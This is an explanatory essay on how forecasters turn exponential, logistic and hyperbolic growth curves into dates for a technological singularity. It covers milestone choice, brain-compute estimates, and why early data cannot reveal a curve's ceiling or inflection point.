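# Exponential trends, S-curves and the dating of a technological singularity

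## Growth curves and the idea of a dated singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period of technological change so fast or so deep that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Later writers predicted when it would happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, predicted it for 2045. By 2026 some people in the AI industry were saying that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity".

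Forecasters usually derive such dates from a growth curve. They measure a quantity, such as the computing power that a thousand dollars buys, over several years and fit a formula to the measurements. They then extend the formula to find the year when the quantity reaches a level that seems to matter. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) call this trend extrapolation in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, and note that its success depends on picking a suitable curve.

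### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If y is the quantity and y′ the speed at which it rises, then

y′ = ky

where k is the percentage rate, 0.02 for 2% a year. Because the rate never changes, the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The length of the interval is the doubling time, which equals about 0.69 divided by k, or roughly 35 years at 2%. The best-known example is Moore's law. As Tsai and colleagues recount, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had about doubled every year since 1959, and he expected similar progress for another decade or longer.

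An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster at first, then more and more slowly towards a limit. The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve:

y′ = ky(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass, and the expression in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. When y is 1% of L, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k, and close to the ceiling it is nearly zero. The inflection point is where the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. On a logistic curve it comes at half the ceiling, so a forecaster who could spot it would know that the quantity had one doubling left. Other S-curves have their inflection points at different levels. On the Gompertz curve, which technology forecasters also use widely, it comes at about 37% of the ceiling, so the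 final level would be 2.7 times the level at that point.

The usual reason to expect a ceiling on growth is that growth consumes resources and resources run out. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that even settling space would not sustain exponential growth for ever, since the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually exceeds a cube. He finds the case for a ceiling on knowledge less obvious. Such a ceiling could exist if the universe held only a finite stock of useful facts, each harder to find than the last, but nobody knows where it would lie.

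Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises with the level:

y′ = ky²

If a quantity's percentage growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Infinitely many such doublings take 50 years in total, so the formula reaches infinity at year 50.

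All three curves in the table start at 100 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 248 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | no value |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | no value |

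After ten years, a measurement error of 3% would hide the differences between the three curves. The hyperbolic curve then diverges from the other two within a generation. The exponential and the logistic stay within 5% of each other for four decades, although only the logistic has a ceiling. The logistic reaches its inflection point only around year 99, and by year 200 the exponential is six times as high.

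Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal heights represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts. The step from 100 to 200 is therefore as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. An exponential curve doubles at regular intervals, so it rises by the same height in each interval and appears as a straight line. Taking the logarithm of y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value and t is the time elapsed, gives ln y = ln y₀ + kt, a line with slope k. The logistic curve starts nearly straight and gradually flattens. The hyperbolic curve bends upwards until it is vertical.

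The logarithmic axis also removes what Kurzweil calls the "knee in the curve", the point where many readers think they see exponential growth turn from nearly flat to steep. On a linear axis, the location of the knee depends on the scale chosen for the vertical axis. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, so a point on it is early or late only in relation to something outside the curve, such as an eventual ceiling or a level that somebody has marked as important.

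### The senses of "singularity"

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Several have little to do with growth curves, and what a date could refer to depends on which meaning is used.

The oldest developed version of the singularity idea is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His claim is about this feedback mechanism and does not depend on whether earlier progress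 followed a smooth curve.

Vinge adopted the mechanism and argued that it limits prediction. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", because people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do. Good had already hinted at this limit in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he declined to guess the operating principles of later machines made by ultraintelligent machines. Vinge applied the limit to what happens after the singularity, but he still forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the forecast might fail. If the brain was far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. The world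 would then have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms human life. He dates it to 2045 by extending long trends in computing power, and he expects human-level machine intelligence by 2029. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that new technologies take over in time to keep overall growth exponential. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) likewise described hardware progress as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

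In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula becomes infinite, as the hyperbolic curve does at year 50. Almost nobody expects a physical quantity to become infinite. Sandberg compares such formulas with theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but remain useful away from those points. In his view, an infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where a factor the model neglects becomes dominant and the nature of growth changes.

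Some writers, among them the forecaster Theodore Modis, place the singularity at the inflection point of a large logistic curve, where change is fastest and about to slow. Someone who uses the word this way could agree with someone who uses it as Kurzweil does that the singularity is near, but hold the opposite view of the decades after it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the main versions of the singularity idea into three schools and argued that their strong forms conflict. The strong form of accelerating change, Kurzweil's school, holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a threshold such as the creation of AI. But a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, for whom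 nobody can see beyond that point. The forecast also contradicts Good, in whose account self-improving machines would outpace the old curve. A date taken from a growth curve therefore belongs to the school of accelerating change. Followers of the other two schools can use the curve to estimate when such machines will arrive, but not to describe what they think happens next.

### Why an exponential needs a milestone

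Sandberg considers growth of the form y′ = gy^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly the quantity feeds its own growth. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and y is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, y becomes infinite at a finite date, and the hyperbolic equation is the case φ = 2. A quantity can also grow far faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite, as in y′ = y(1 + ln y), although squaring the logarithm produces an infinity at a finite date. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1, and the singularity he dates to 2045 is not a mathematical one.

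An exponential curve therefore contains no special year. To get a date from one, the forecaster has to choose a milestone level, M, and date the event to when the quantity reaches it. Estimates of M can differ widely. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) of the human brain, while others suspected a shortfall of as much as ten orders of magnitude. The first gap is about 10 doublings and the second about 33. If, for illustration, computing power doubles every two years, machines would match the brain in 2012 on the first estimate and around 2058 on the second, even though both assume the same trend.

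Formulas that reach infinity at a finite time may also need a milestone to give a date. In a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles faster as the community of human and artificial researchers grows. Sandberg calculated that the model reaches a singularity after 4.6 years at one level of spending, 11 years at a tenth of that level and 21.5 years at a hundredth. But these years are counted from when machines approach human ability at research, and the model does not give a date for that.

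### The argument and its rival

One argument against near dates concedes a good deal to the people who propose them. It has three premises:

1. The trend is real. The measured quantity has been growing roughly as the forecasters say.
2. The present position on the curve is uncertain. The data do not settle how far the quantity still has to rise before it reaches the milestone, or how close it is to a ceiling.
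3. The date is sensitive to that position. A small misjudgement of where the present lies moves the predicted year by decades.

These premises do not establish the direction of the error, since a forecaster could place the present too early or too late on the curve. The argument therefore adds the claim that the present is earlier on the curve than forecasters assume, and that milestones they expect within a few years will come decades later.

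The opposite warning is against predicting that a rising curve is about to bend. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave solar power as an example. Year after year, he wrote, the International Energy Agency predicted in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that growth in new installations would level off, but the growth continued.

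Alexander's leading example came from AI. The research organisation METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR reported exponential growth since 2019 and held that S-curves fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. According to *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic released models the day the paper appeared, and those models kept to the exponential trend. Alexander grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but he argues that analysts have no reason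 to expect the bend just when they happen to be looking.

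## How a growth curve becomes a date, and what moves the date

Alexander and the people he argues against disagree about where a curve will go, but both need the same arithmetic to turn a curve into a year. For an exponential the arithmetic is short. If a quantity stands at y₀ today and doubles every D years, it goes through T/D doublings in T years and then stands at y₀ × 2^(T/D). Setting this equal to the milestone level M and solving for T gives

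T = D × log₂(M/y₀)

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Log₂ of 8 is 3, because three doublings multiply a quantity by eight. The wait is therefore the number of remaining doublings multiplied by the time each one takes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this calculation for machine intelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and asked when such machines would match the human brain. His lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was about six doublings away, and his upper estimate, 10¹⁷, was about sixteen. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he dated the first level to between 2004 and 2008 and the second to 2015 or 2024. The formula alone gives dates up to two years earlier from the same figures.

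M and y₀ enter the formula only as a ratio, so an error in either has the same effect. If the ratio is 1,000 times larger than the forecaster thought, the milestone arrives about ten doublings later. That is 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years and 3.3 years if it doubles every four months. Bostrom noted that raising his upper estimate tenfold would add only three to five years.

Misjudging the present position by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, whatever the size of the gap. The argument for later dates, which holds that a small misjudgement can move the date by decades, therefore works only if the doubling time is long. Moving the date by 20 years takes a thousandfold error when the doubling time is two years, and an error of 60 doublings, a factor of about 10¹⁸, when it is four months. An error that large is unlikely, so a fast trend will miss its date by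 decades only if growth slows.

Forecasters have to decide which machines to count when they measure the present level, though this input seems the safest of the three because it can be measured. Bostrom used the world's best supercomputer, and added that AI researchers might wait up to a decade longer for machines of the same power.

### Errors in the growth rate

Closing a million-fold gap takes about 20 doublings, which is 30, 40 or 60 years at doubling times of 1.5, 2 or 3 years. The corresponding growth rates are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 doublings a year, so the fast and slow cases are equally far from the middle one. Yet the fast case brings the date forward by 10 years, while the slow case delays it by 20.

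The asymmetry arises because the wait equals the number of doublings divided by the growth rate. As the rate falls towards zero, the wait grows without limit, but no rate can reduce the wait below zero. A forecaster who is unsure about the rate should therefore spread the possible dates further on the late side. Uncertainty about the gap does not skew the dates in this way, because a gap 1,000 times larger than expected delays the date by as many years as a gap 1,000 times smaller brings it forward.

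Bostrom's paper shows that forecasters in the 1990s knew the growth rate only roughly. In his account, the doubling time in Moore's law had started at one year, lengthened to two and then returned to about one, so someone citing the law could have meant any of these. He trusted the trend for about fifteen years, until roughly 2012, but both of his dates for the higher estimate of the brain's computing power fell after that.

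### What a ceiling does to the date

Let s be the share of its ceiling that a quantity on a logistic curve has reached. The ratio of the used share to the unused share, s/(1 − s), grows exponentially throughout. While s is small, the unused share is close to 1, so the ratio almost equals s. The exponential that matches the early part of the curve therefore matches this ratio along the whole curve.

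The matching exponential reaches the milestone when the ratio equals M/L. The logistic reaches it only when the ratio equals M/L divided by (1 − M/L). The second figure is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − M/L), and growing by that factor takes

delay = −log₂(1 − M/L) doublings

where each doubling takes as long as it did early on the curve.

| Milestone as a share of the ceiling | Delay in early doublings | Delay if the early doubling time is two years |
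|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 1 | 2 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 13.3 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 20 years |
| 100% or more | never arrives | never arrives |

These figures illustrate the formula and don't come from any published forecast. They suggest that a ceiling seldom delays a milestone by decades. With a two-year doubling time, the delay reaches 20 years only if the milestone is within 0.1% of the ceiling. In most other cases, the ceiling either delays the milestone by a few years or makes it unreachable.

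In practice, forecasters extend the growth rate they can measure now. A hypothetical quantity on a logistic curve doubled every two years early on and has now reached 10% of its ceiling. Its growth rate has fallen by a tenth, so it now doubles every 2.2 years. A milestone at 90% of the ceiling is nine times the present level, or 3.2 doublings away, so extending the current rate gives a wait of 7.0 years. On the logistic curve, however, the ratio s/(1 − s), where s is the share of the ceiling reached, has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That takes 6.3 doublings at the early rate, or 12.7 years. The forecast would be more than five years too early, although growth had slowed by only a tenth when it was made.

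Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimates when researchers might achieve whole brain emulation, a software copy of the workings of a human brain. For each of 100,000 simulated scenarios, Sandberg randomly drew the level of detail the copy needs, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, and an S-curve for computing power with an uncertain ceiling, fitted to resampled historical data. He also drew dates for the necessary scanning technology and neuroscience. The date of emulation in each scenario is when the scanning, the neuroscience and enough affordable computing power are all available.

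Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, a quarter had it before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. The dates spread further after the median than before it, partly because emulation has to wait for the slowest of three technologies. In 20% of all scenarios, emulation never arrived because computing power levelled off below what it required.

With an older set of hardware data, the median date for the successful scenarios became earlier, 2059, but the share of all scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose to 51%. Fewer than half of the scenarios succeeded, so there was no median date over the full set. Comparing only the medians for successful scenarios would wrongly suggest that the older data favoured early emulation. Sandberg says that the inputs are largely his own guesses and that nobody should take the 20% as a serious bound on the probability.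 His simulation is still a useful warning about dates that apply only if emulation ever arrives.

### Three meanings of "earlier on the curve"

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an interview published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He meant that AI systems were close to a milestone he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he put the chance of reaching it within ten years at 90%. He did not mean that progress was about to flatten as it does on an S-curve, and the curve could keep rising after the milestone.

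The phrase "earlier on the curve" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that today's level is further below the milestone than forecasters assume, in which case M/y₀ is larger, more doublings remain and the date is later.

It can also mean that the present lies further below the ceiling, which leaves more room for growth. If today's growth rate is the same, the milestone then comes sooner. With a ceiling ten times higher than in the example above, the quantity stands at 1% of the ceiling and the milestone at 9%, and the wait on the logistic curve falls from 12.7 years to 7.2. A higher ceiling can also make it possible to reach a milestone that a lower one would have ruled out.

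People also call a technology "early" when they think it is in a slow phase before faster growth. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away and the doubling time is now two years. If the doubling time stays at two years for the next two doublings and then falls to one year, the milestone arrives in 12 years instead of 20. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time keeps shortening.

The argument that milestones will come decades later because we are earlier on the curve works only if "earlier" means further below the milestone. If AI is an immature technology with enormous room to improve, that is a reason to expect more progress, and possibly faster progress. To support a later date, someone would have to show that the milestone is higher than forecasters think, or that the present level is lower.

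### The supposed knee

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that a singularity feels near because of the way people draw exponentials. On a linear chart, an exponential appears to shoot upwards at the end of the chart, wherever the chart ends. Since charts usually end at the present, the singularity always seems about to happen.

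On a linear chart with the latest measurement at the top, an exponential stays below a tenth of the chart's height until 3.3 doublings before the end. With a two-year doubling time, the visible take-off therefore always occupies the last six or seven years. Ten years later the quantity is 32 times larger, and on a redrawn chart the old end point sits at 3% of the height, in what now looks like the flat part. Kelly added to his essay a series of charts by Philip Winston in which each stretch that looks vertical comes to look flat as the curve continues. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a "traveling mirage" and that the concept is meaningless.

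Kurzweil, whose book was Kelly's main target, agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he argued that some levels matter more than others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far larger consequences.

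A fixed level also has a fixed date. Suppose M is 1,000 times the level of the year 2000 and the doubling time is two years. A forecaster in 2000 calculates a wait of 20 years. By 2010 five of the ten doublings have happened, and a second forecaster calculates a wait of 10 years. Both arrive at 2020, although each sees a take-off at the right-hand edge of the chart. Kelly's argument therefore counts against inferring that an event is near because the curve looks steep, but not against a date calculated from a milestone. If a predicted event stays 20 years away decade after decade, either growth has slowed or forecasters have raised the milestone.

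Kelly also cited a chart by Kurzweil on which major events in evolution and technology fall along a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which seemed to show the singularity happening now. Kelly remarked that if Benjamin Franklin had done the same in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. Kurzweil replied that the extension was invalid because both axes are logarithmic. A straight line can be extrapolated only when the time axis is linear. By his own account, the chart showed only that change had accelerated, so neither he nor his critics could use it to date the singularity.

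When Kelly's argument reappeared on Substack in 2026, a reader objected that a major transition need not involve an unusual rate of change, because conditions can change smoothly until the system abruptly reorganises itself. A reply, apparently Kelly's own, conceded the point and added that such a transition could come "any day now". If the reader is right, there may be a level at which the transition happens, but the smooth curve leading up to it doesn't show where that level is.

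Theodore Modis argues that natural growth follows S-curves and that a runaway singularity therefore cannot happen. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) proposed defining the knee as the moment when an S-curve visibly departs from its matching exponential. He suggested a gap of 15%, which appears when the quantity has reached 13% of its ceiling, leaving room for about a sevenfold increase. He also placed the moment when growth began to matter to society at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling in three cases: American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population. He therefore concluded that at most a fourteenfold increase remains after a knee, too little for a singularity.

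This definition is weak because nobody can tell whether a quantity has reached 13% of its ceiling without knowing the ceiling. Modis took his ceilings from fitted curves, and for transistors he forced the curve to level off by the late 2020s. He also chose the moment when each trend began to matter. Three cases picked this way provide little support for a general rule about how much growth remains.

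### Choosing the milestone level

The best-known early forecasts set M to the number of operations per second that a human brain performs, and predicted when a computer would match it. Nobody can measure that number directly. Bostrom got his upper estimate by multiplying rough figures for the number of neurons, the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the information in each signal. His lower estimate came from Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, so Bostrom's dates for them lie 11 to 16 years apart.

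The full range of estimates is much wider. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the research group AI Impacts collected estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, some of which it did not find credible. The lowest and highest are 53 doublings apart, or 106 years at a two-year doubling time.

Much of the disagreement is about how closely a computer has to imitate the brain. In a 2008 study that AI Impacts summarises, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for three levels of detail that experts at a workshop had considered most plausible. They also estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy that much computing power, using separate trends for commodity computers and supercomputers.

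| What the emulation reproduces | Operations per second | Commodity computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Their detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Their chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The choice of level of detail moves the date by 45 years on the commodity trend and by 25 years on the supercomputer trend, which has the shorter doubling time. At the lowest level of detail, the choice of trend moves the date by 23 years. A high enough estimate of the brain's computing power can move the date past 2100. In a blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that power by comparing the brain's biological machinery with artificial neural networks, and concluded that a singularity before 2100 was unlikely (Dettmers, 2015).

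Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and narrowed the range. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ still takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years at a two-year doubling time. Carlsmith also avoids calling any one number "equivalent" to the brain. He estimates what would suffice, and a machine that worked more efficiently than a brain might need less.

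By 2020 computers had passed many of these levels. Carlsmith puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, above Bostrom's upper estimate and within the period Bostrom had given for reaching it. The 1998 calculation was a good forecast of hardware. But Carlsmith stresses that sufficient hardware does not mean AI as capable as the brain will follow soon, because somebody still has to create the software.

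In machine learning, training a system often takes far more computing power than running it. One image-recognition system that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train. A milestone based on the speed of a working brain leaves out the computing power needed for training. Lack of knowledge can also be the obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

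In *Singularity missed* (2024), Filip Piekniewski, a blogger critical of AI forecasts, objects to a chart on which Kurzweil marks the levels of various animal brains, though he does not dispute the growth of computing power. The chart shows a $1,000 computer matching an insect in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive, so Piekniewski argues that a machine with an insect's abilities should be able to carry a grenade to an enemy position and fly back on its own. But in 2024 people were still flying the drones in Ukraine by remote control. He concludes that the forecast was at least two decades late and that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

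If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a delay of 23 years means the insect label was too low by a factor of about 3,000. This is the first meaning of "earlier on the curve", and if the factor is right, it supports a date decades later. But the drone test measures the factor only roughly, because armies have reasons unrelated to computing power to keep a person in control of a weapon, and a drone also depends on its sensors and software.

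The step from insects to people is weaker still. Piekniewski assumes that the human label is wrong by as many years as the insect label, and that machines will acquire abilities in the chart's order of animals. Machines have not followed that order. By 2024 language models could write essays and computer programs, which no insect or rodent can do, but there was still no autonomous bee-like drone. If the drone lacked the right software, moving the insect label further along the computing curve does not correct the forecast, because the curve measures only computing power. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by measuring what AI systems can do, although a forecaster still has to choose the task length that counts as the milestone.

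## Why early data do not show the ceiling or the turning point

A forecaster needs to know the ceiling as well as the milestone, because a quantity that levels off below the milestone never reaches it. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting technology with neural networks, points out that forecasts are most useful while a technology is still emerging. At that stage, however, measurements contain the least information about where growth will stop.

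### Growth and the slowing term

Many kinds of growth that eventually level off obey the equation

y′ = kH(y)y

where k is the early growth rate and H(y) is a slowing term. H is close to 1 while y is small, so growth starts out exponential. As y approaches the ceiling L, H falls to zero and growth stops. On a logistic curve H is 1 − y/L, and other S-curves have other slowing terms.

The ceiling L affects growth only through H, the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, and a forecaster can measure only the product kH, which is the current percentage growth rate. While a logistic quantity rises from 1% to 2% of its ceiling, H falls from 0.99 to 0.98, so the measured growth rate gives k to within 2%. To learn anything about L, the forecaster has to detect that the growth rate fell by about one part in a hundred while the quantity doubled.

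With some slowing terms there is nothing to notice. Suppose H is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L, which mathematicians write as

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Up to half the ceiling, the second expression is at least 1, so H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Beyond that point, H falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling.

Two such curves both start at 1 and double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. They are identical until they reach 50, a little after year 11. The first then begins to flatten and reaches 90 about three years later, while the second keeps doubling until it reaches 500. No measurement made before year 11, however precise, can distinguish the two. A forecaster who knew the form of H could conclude only that the ceiling is at least twice the present level.

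This is a failure of identifiability: the available data cannot, even in principle, distinguish one set of curve parameters from another. Before year 11, the data identify k but not L. How much this matters depends on the milestone. Both curves reach 40 at the same time, so someone forecasting that milestone can ignore the ceiling. The first curve never reaches 200, while the second passes it soon after year 15.

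Real growth can behave similarly when what eventually stops it is unrelated to what governed it earlier. The first buyers of a new product are usually enthusiasts. If ordinary households decide whether to buy it on a different basis, early sales contain no information about how many households eventually will.

### Small errors and large differences

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, so three exact measurements are enough to calculate its growth-rate parameter, its ceiling and the date of its inflection point. But small errors in the measurements cause much larger errors in the results.

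A 1% error in one early measurement can greatly change the estimated ceiling or remove it. The logistic curve tabulated earlier starts at 100, has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches about 148 in year 20. The ceiling can be calculated from its exact values for years 0, 10 and 20. If the measurement for year 10 is 1% too high, the logistic curve through the three points has a ceiling of 309, so the growth looks nearly half finished by year 20. If it is 1% too low, the curve has no ceiling and reaches infinity, a mathematical singularity, around year 90.

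Better data help only when the ceiling noticeably affects the level. The next table compares two logistic curves that have the same k and start from the same level, far below either ceiling. One ceiling is twice as high as the other.

| Share of the lower ceiling reached | How much higher the other curve stands |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% |

At 10% of the lower ceiling, a forecaster needs measurements accurate to better than 5% to tell the two curves apart. Even then, a slightly different growth rate could explain the difference. If the record begins at 0.1% of the lower ceiling, lowering the higher curve's growth rate, k, by about 1% makes the two curves equal at the latest point.

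A small error in the ceiling L changes the predicted level in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used. A small error in the growth rate k changes it, after a given time, in proportion to the share still unused. Early data are therefore useful mainly for estimating k, and late data mainly for estimating L. The shift occurs around the inflection point, where both shares are one half.

Up to its inflection point, a logistic curve can look like an exponential. The standard logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at x = 0. The exponential 0.51e^(0.69x) stays close to this curve up to x = 0 but never flattens.

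| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 8.06 |

Between x = −5 and the inflection point, the S-curve and the exponential are never more than 0.02 apart, and nobody could distinguish them on a linear chart with a little noise. By x = 4, the exponential is eight times as high. If the data stop at a quarter of the ceiling, a different exponential, 0.64e^(0.85x), stays within 0.004 of the S-curve.

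The resemblance is weaker on a logarithmic axis, where the first exponential starts 2.4 times as high as the logistic. A forecaster whose measurements went back to x = −5 with errors of 10% could reject the exponential. If the measurements began at x = −2, the same forecaster probably could not, because the two curves stay within 8% of each other from there to the inflection point, while the quantity quadruples.

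### Forecasts from simulated data

Simulations can measure how far such forecasts go wrong, because the person who generates the data knows the true ceiling. For a blog post, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook drew 16 points at random times from the standard logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 1, and added noise of 0.05. He planned to repeat the fit 1,000 times. His software could not find a best fit with points between x = −5 and x = −2, where the curve reaches 12% of its ceiling, or with points up to x = 0, the inflection point. With points up to x = 2, or 88% of the ceiling, the estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to x = 3, or 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Using more points narrowed the range where the software had succeeded, but did not help where it had failed.

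A reader of Cook's post tried a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible values even when there is no clear best fit. With 10,000 points from the early part of the curve, it put the growth rate between 0.91 and 1.01, a range that includes the true value of 1. The ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained very uncertain, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces almost the same early data.

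One blogger simulated noisy data from an S-curve and refitted the curve after each new point. The best fit was still wrong after more than 40 points, when the data had reached the steep middle of the curve. It became accurate only once the points had started to level off.

However, Cook's test understates how informative early data can be. At x = −5 the quantity is 0.007, so his noise of 0.05 is seven times as large. Errors in technology data are often proportional to the measured value, which makes early points much more informative. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) in the fitted ceiling for 16 evenly spaced points between x = −5 and x = 0. The figures come from a linear approximation that becomes rough when errors are large.

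| Error in each measurement | Growth rate unknown | Growth rate known |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the ceiling | 82% | 31% |
| 10% of the measured value | 25% | 14% |

Debecker and Modis (1994) reached a similar result in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* by fitting some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and tabulating the expected errors. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Modis's later paper *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives the confidence as 95%. The lower figure seems safer, since passages from his 1992 book *Prediction*, reproduced in the blog post *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), also give 90%.

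A forecast within 20% is useful to a company that wants to know how much of a market is left. It comes late for anyone dating a distant milestone, because a logistic quantity halfway up its curve can double only once more. The rule also assumes that the growth is logistic and that the data cover half the curve. Forecasters can check the second assumption only if they already know the ceiling.

### The bias towards a turning point now

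A logistic curve fitted too early tends to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level, because high ceilings all produce nearly the same early data. Ceilings of ten and a thousand times the present level both give a nearly exponential curve so far, while a ceiling of twice the present level gives a visible bend.

If chance errors make the latest measurements slightly low, growth seems to be slowing and a low ceiling fits best. If the errors make them slightly high, the best-fitting curve may have no finite ceiling. The software then fails or returns an enormous number, which the forecaster is likely to discard, so the estimates that forecasters keep are mostly too low. In the three-point example, an error of 1% in one direction put the ceiling at 2.1 times the latest measurement, with the inflection point just ahead, while the same error in the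 other direction gave no ceiling.

Cook's largest misses were overestimates, but his successful fits used data from well beyond the inflection point. Once a quantity has reached 88% of its ceiling, an estimate of that ceiling can't be much too low. With earlier data, the bias toward low estimates can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve.

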